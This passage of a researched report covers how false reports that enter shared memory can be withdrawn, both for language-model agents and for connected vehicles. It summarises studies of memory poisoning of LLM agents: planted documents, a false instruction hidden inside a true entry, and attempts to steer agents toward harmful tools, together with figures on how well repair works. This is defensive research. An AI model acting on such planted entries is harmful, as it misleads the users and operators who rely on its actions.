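In another test, on 400 attempts to make an agent choose a harmful tool, the method reduced the share that succeeded from 6.5% to zero. A plain list of trusted tools worked just as well. In a test on deceptive requests, the method had to block more harmless cases to prevent more unsafe responses. When the researchers let it block at most 1% of harmless cases, it stopped none of the unsafe responses. At a limit of 5%, unsafe responses fell from 68% to 7%, and at 25% they fell to 2%.

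For the payments tip, the check for shared origins is the most promising part. If every copy carried a link to the original test-account run, forty agents repeating the tip would count as one source, and the software could hold the entry until someone tried it on the live system. This works only if the records are complete and accurate. The researchers have not yet tested forged origins or a corrupted register of sources, and their four-round test followed a single agent rather than a fleet writing to one memory.

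## Can a false report be withdrawn after agents have relied on it?

Agents can fully withdraw a false report only if they recorded what they based on it. Deleting the report is usually easy, but finding the conclusions that depend on it is harder, and some actions cannot be reversed.

In the Canal Bridge example, a false forum post about a closure led a city's agent to divert Saturday's buses. When the city learns that the bridge is open, it has four separate jobs:

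- Delete the entry about the bridge, so that no other agent reads it.
- Correct the conclusions that agents drew from it, such as the new bus route.
- Exclude the source, so that the forum's next false post doesn't enter the store.
- Reverse the actions, for example by calling back the buses and telling passengers.

Doing one of these jobs doesn't do the others. For instance, deleting the false report of a motorway closure near Wiesbaden could not bring back drivers who had already turned off.

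### Recording the reason for each belief

In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, which stores each belief with the reasons for it. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) explains that the software marks the beliefs it currently accepts as IN and the rest as OUT. When someone withdraws a premise, the software uses the stored reasons to find and recheck every belief that depended on it. A belief stays IN if at least one complete set of reasons for it is still IN.

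In the bus example, suppose the city's calendar also lists a football match near Station Road on Saturday. The agents have drawn three conclusions:

| Conclusion | Recorded reasons | After the bridge report is withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Buses should use Station Road | Canal Bridge is closed | OUT |
| The school trip should leave 15 minutes early | Buses should use Station Road | OUT |
| Station Road will be busy | Buses should use Station Road, or there is a football match | IN |

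Deleting only the bridge report would leave the first two conclusions in place, but deleting everything that agents had ever linked to it would also remove the third, which the match still justifies.

The software must also reject circular reasons. Otherwise, if the bus plan and the school trip cited each other, both could stay IN after the forum post was withdrawn.

Johan de Kleer's 1986 version labels each belief with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. The label for "Station Road will be busy" would contain two sets, one with the bridge report and one with the match. *PACMI* (2026) explains that this allows several contexts to exist side by side. A planner could compare Saturday's plan with and without the forum post before anyone had settled whether the post was true.

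Withdrawing a belief is different from asserting its opposite. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) traces this distinction to classical theories of belief change. Once the city discards the forum post, it has no evidence that the bridge is closed, but it still needs evidence that the bridge is open before sending buses across.

### Reasons that nobody wrote down

Truth maintenance works only if the software has a record of the reasons for each conclusion, but language-model agents often save conclusions without them. *PACMI*, which applies Doyle's idea to agents' memory, therefore uses a language model to infer how new evidence relates to older entries.

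*TRACE* (2026) looks for entries invalidated by later ones in two steps. A scanner proposes many pairs of entries in which the later one might invalidate the earlier one, then a verifier checks each pair against the original observations. For example, a later conversation about trains doesn't invalidate a travel itinerary, but a confirmed change of destination can invalidate a recommendation tied to the old destination. Both steps depend on a model's judgement, so the method can miss a hidden dependency.

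Both systems can keep an invalid entry on record. *TRACE* excludes it from current use, and *PACMI* makes it available for questions about the past. Someone investigating why the buses took Station Road, for example, would need to see the false report.

A repair can also stop halfway. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) gives a rule for what to recheck at each step:

Sₜ = Desc*(Cₜ ∪ Dₜ₋₁) ∩ V

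Cₜ contains the sources that have changed, and Dₜ₋₁ contains the checks that failed last time. Desc* adds everything derived from them, directly or indirectly, and V limits the result to stored items such as claims and plans. If the software corrected the bus plan on Monday but could not finish checking the school trip, the trip would still be on Tuesday's list.

### How long should a report last?

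An expiry time removes a false entry even if nobody discovers that it is false, but it removes true entries too. The right time depends on how long entries of that kind usually stay true. If they stay true for an average time m, and are equally likely to stop being true at any moment, the share still true after time T is

e^(−T/m).

The table applies this formula to two kinds of entry, with invented averages.

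| Entry | Average time it stays true | Expiry time | Share still true at expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object on the road | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 51% |
| Object on the road | 30 minutes | 90 minutes | 5% |
| Fact about a software service | 1 year | 90 days | 78% |
| Fact about a software service | 1 year | 3 years | 5% |

To discard only 5% of true entries too early, the map would have to keep a road hazard for 90 minutes and the software store would have to keep a fact for three years. An unchallenged false entry would last just as long. Ninety minutes may be tolerable, but three years is not, so long-lived facts need periodic confirmation, as in the cq design, as well as an expiry date.

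An expiry date is useful only if agents keep it when they copy the entry. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a supplier's document with a payment procedure valid until 30 June. An agent saves the procedure without the date, and on 13 July it sends a payment to an obsolete account.

*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) measured the drawbacks of expiry in a simulated office with six language models. Details from outside documents expired after 20 sessions unless the user confirmed them. With no attacker, three models that had always found the details they needed without expiry lacked them for 1–4% of requests with it. The other three lacked needed details for 5–7% of requests, up one to three percentage points, partly because they had never saved some of them.

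User confirmation preserved useful facts because the software then treated them as the user's own statements. It required one exchange with the user for each of the 15 outside facts, or 14% of requests. However, the simulated user always knew the right answer, and a real user might not.

### Revoking a vehicle's credentials

Connected-vehicle systems deal mainly with the source of false reports. A car that sends false positions under a valid certificate can keep doing so until someone repairs it or withdraws its credentials.

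ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service* (2026), also known as TS 103 759, specifies how one vehicle reports another:

1. The vehicle checks incoming messages against earlier messages, its map and its own sensors. It might notice that a reported position lies inside a building, or that a change of position doesn't fit the reported speed.
2. If it decides to report the sender, it prepares a signed and encrypted report containing the suspicious message, the sender's certificate and the check that failed.
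3. It uploads the report when it has a connection, perhaps through home Wi-Fi or at a garage.
4. A central body called the Misbehaviour Authority investigates and decides on a response. The reporting vehicle doesn't wait for the decision.

ETSI counts both faulty and malicious senders as misbehaving, since either can mislead other drivers. The cause matters more in the authority's choice of remedy. 5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection for V2X* (2024) recommends repairs or software updates for faults, and suspension for senders that are malicious, dangerous or repeatedly wrong. It also notes that doing nothing may be best if the problem is mild or brief.

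An authority can suspend a vehicle in several ways. A revocation list goes to other vehicles, which then reject messages signed with the listed certificates. This works less well for a fault shared by a whole fleet, because a list with millions of entries could slow down every vehicle that checks it. A denylist goes only to the bodies that issue certificates, so the vehicle gets no new ones but can keep using those it has. A third option keeps a vehicle's future certificates locked and withholds the code that unlocks them.

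Revocation is too slow to stop the first false report. 5GAA says that a full cycle of detection and remedy can take a week, and until then receivers have to rely on their own checks. Revocation also applies only from a set time onwards, and it doesn't find or delete earlier reports from the same car that other vehicles have copied into their maps.

Europe and North America have both standardised misbehaviour reports, but not the decisions that follow them. The European certificate policy of 2018 left the requirements for misbehaviour reporting to a future release, and ETSI still described them as deferred in January 2026. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (2018) describes a United States design in which misbehaviour reporting and revocation are two of the four main functions. SAE International's *V2X Misbehavior Reporting* (2024) defines a report format. But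 5GAA's *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025) found no common certificate policy in the United States or Canada, and described individual providers' policies as incomplete. Neither region appears to publish how long revocations take in practice or how many are mistaken.

### Readmitting a vehicle

A mistaken revocation can exclude an honest vehicle, such as one that other cars blamed because it saw an object from a different side. 5GAA warns that without consistent conditions for each remedy, the results may be unfair. It lists four ways back into the system:

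- The suspension ends automatically after some time.
- The vehicle passes a remote check, for example after a software update.
- A technician inspects it in person.
- A technician replaces parts and then checks it.

The work needed to reinstate a vehicle depends on the type of suspension. A vehicle with locked certificates needs only its unlocking code, and one that has lost some certificates needs new ones. After full revocation, the issuer has to set up a new chain of linked certificates, which 5GAA calls significantly more complicated.

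These checks suit a vehicle with a fault. An honest vehicle should pass an inspection, but if the authority had misread a real difference in viewpoint, it could make the same mistake at the next junction. To prevent that, the authority would have to correct its reasoning and the trust scores based on it.

### Removing false entries from agents' memory

With language-model agents, the first problem is finding the entries that came from a bad source. At the end of each run, Motwani withdrew every document that contained planted text. When the agents' notes recorded no source, 67–93% of the planted items they had saved were still in memory afterwards, depending on the model. When the software labelled each note with its source, none remained.

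The test did not measure how many true entries disappeared with the false ones. The labels covered whole sessions, so a true fact that an agent noted in the same session as a planted document would have disappeared too.

Chen and colleagues did check whether true entries were lost. They used 310 cases to poison the memories of 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and language model, then asked each agent to repair its memory without telling it which entry was false. On average, the agents removed or neutralised the false content in 86.3% of poisoned cases, kept every required true memory in 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. The retention measure is strict, since losing one required memory counted as failure.

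The rate of fully successful memory repair ranged from 21% to 93%. With the same model, GPT-5.5, and the same memory system, A-MEM, the rate was 93% in the agent software OpenClaw and 24% in Hermes, so repair depends on how the parts work together. Each case ran only once, and the repair began before any agent had used the false entry in a later task, so the results provide little evidence about correcting conclusions drawn from that entry.

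Some false content is hard to remove because it shares an entry with something true. *memorywire* (2026) tested seven recovery procedures on 30 planted false entries. Deleting everything from untrusted sources worked best and removed four of the five kinds of false entry. The fifth kind hid a false instruction inside a true entry from a trusted source, and no automatic procedure could remove it without destroying the true part. The system sets such entries aside for a person to review.

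The best procedure scored 0.64 on a scale that combines three shares: false entries removed (E), useful knowledge kept (U) and resistance to the false content returning (R):

score = R × 2EU / (E + U)

A procedure that removed every false entry, lost half of the useful knowledge and let no false entries return would score 0.67. One that removed only half of the false entries but kept all the useful knowledge would score the same. The combined score therefore can't replace separate figures for removal and loss.

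### Removing what agents derived from an entry

The clearest figures on derived entries come from LinEra, a system described in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*. It records everything the model could see when it wrote an entry, and makes the entry unreadable if someone deletes any of those sources. Researchers tested it on ten long conversations by deleting 1% of the messages:

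| What the model saw when writing | Derived entries erased | Question-answering score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sessions | 73.0% | 27.8 | 13.8 |
| Four messages at a time | 3.8% | 31.8 | 30.7 |

With whole sessions, deleting a small amount of source material erased most of the memory and halved the score. Much of the difference comes from the number of messages behind each entry. If each message has a 1% chance of deletion, an entry based on four messages has a 3.9% chance (1 − 0.99⁴) of losing at least one, while an entry based on 100 messages has a 63% chance. Many of the erased entries may not have used the deleted message, since LinEra counts everything the model saw as a source. The scores were also measured before the system had rebuilt any entries from the remaining messages.

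LinEra's test involved ordinary deletion, not poisoning. In a separate study described in the same survey, an agent repeatedly turned its past work into new skills, some of them harmful. Removing the original harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance. Removing all the skills descended from them recovered more, but not all of it, and the researchers could do this only because they knew exactly which skills those were.

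There appears to be no published experiment in which several agents in a fleet rely on a poisoned store, someone repairs it, and the researchers measure both the derived entries removed and the useful knowledge lost.

### Restoring an earlier copy

An operator who doesn't know what depends on a false report can restore a copy of the memory from before the report arrived. If the report about Canal Bridge came in on Tuesday and the city discovered the mistake on Friday, Monday night's copy would contain neither the report nor anything derived from it. It would also lack everything true that the agents had learned since. Restoring an old copy can also bring back other false entries that someone deleted after the copy was made, unless the software reapplies those deletions.

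*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes a more selective method that traces which memories led to which actions, keeps whatever has independent support, and redoes only the affected steps. This method improved immediate recovery and used fewer resources, but some of the faults came back later.

Restoring the memory doesn't undo what agents have already done outside it. ChronoMem, a system that restores whole copies, explicitly excludes such effects. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) argues that recovery needs records linking evidence and memory to the actions that followed. With such records, the city's agent could find every passenger it had told about the diversion and send a correction, but this would be too late for anyone who had already missed the bus.
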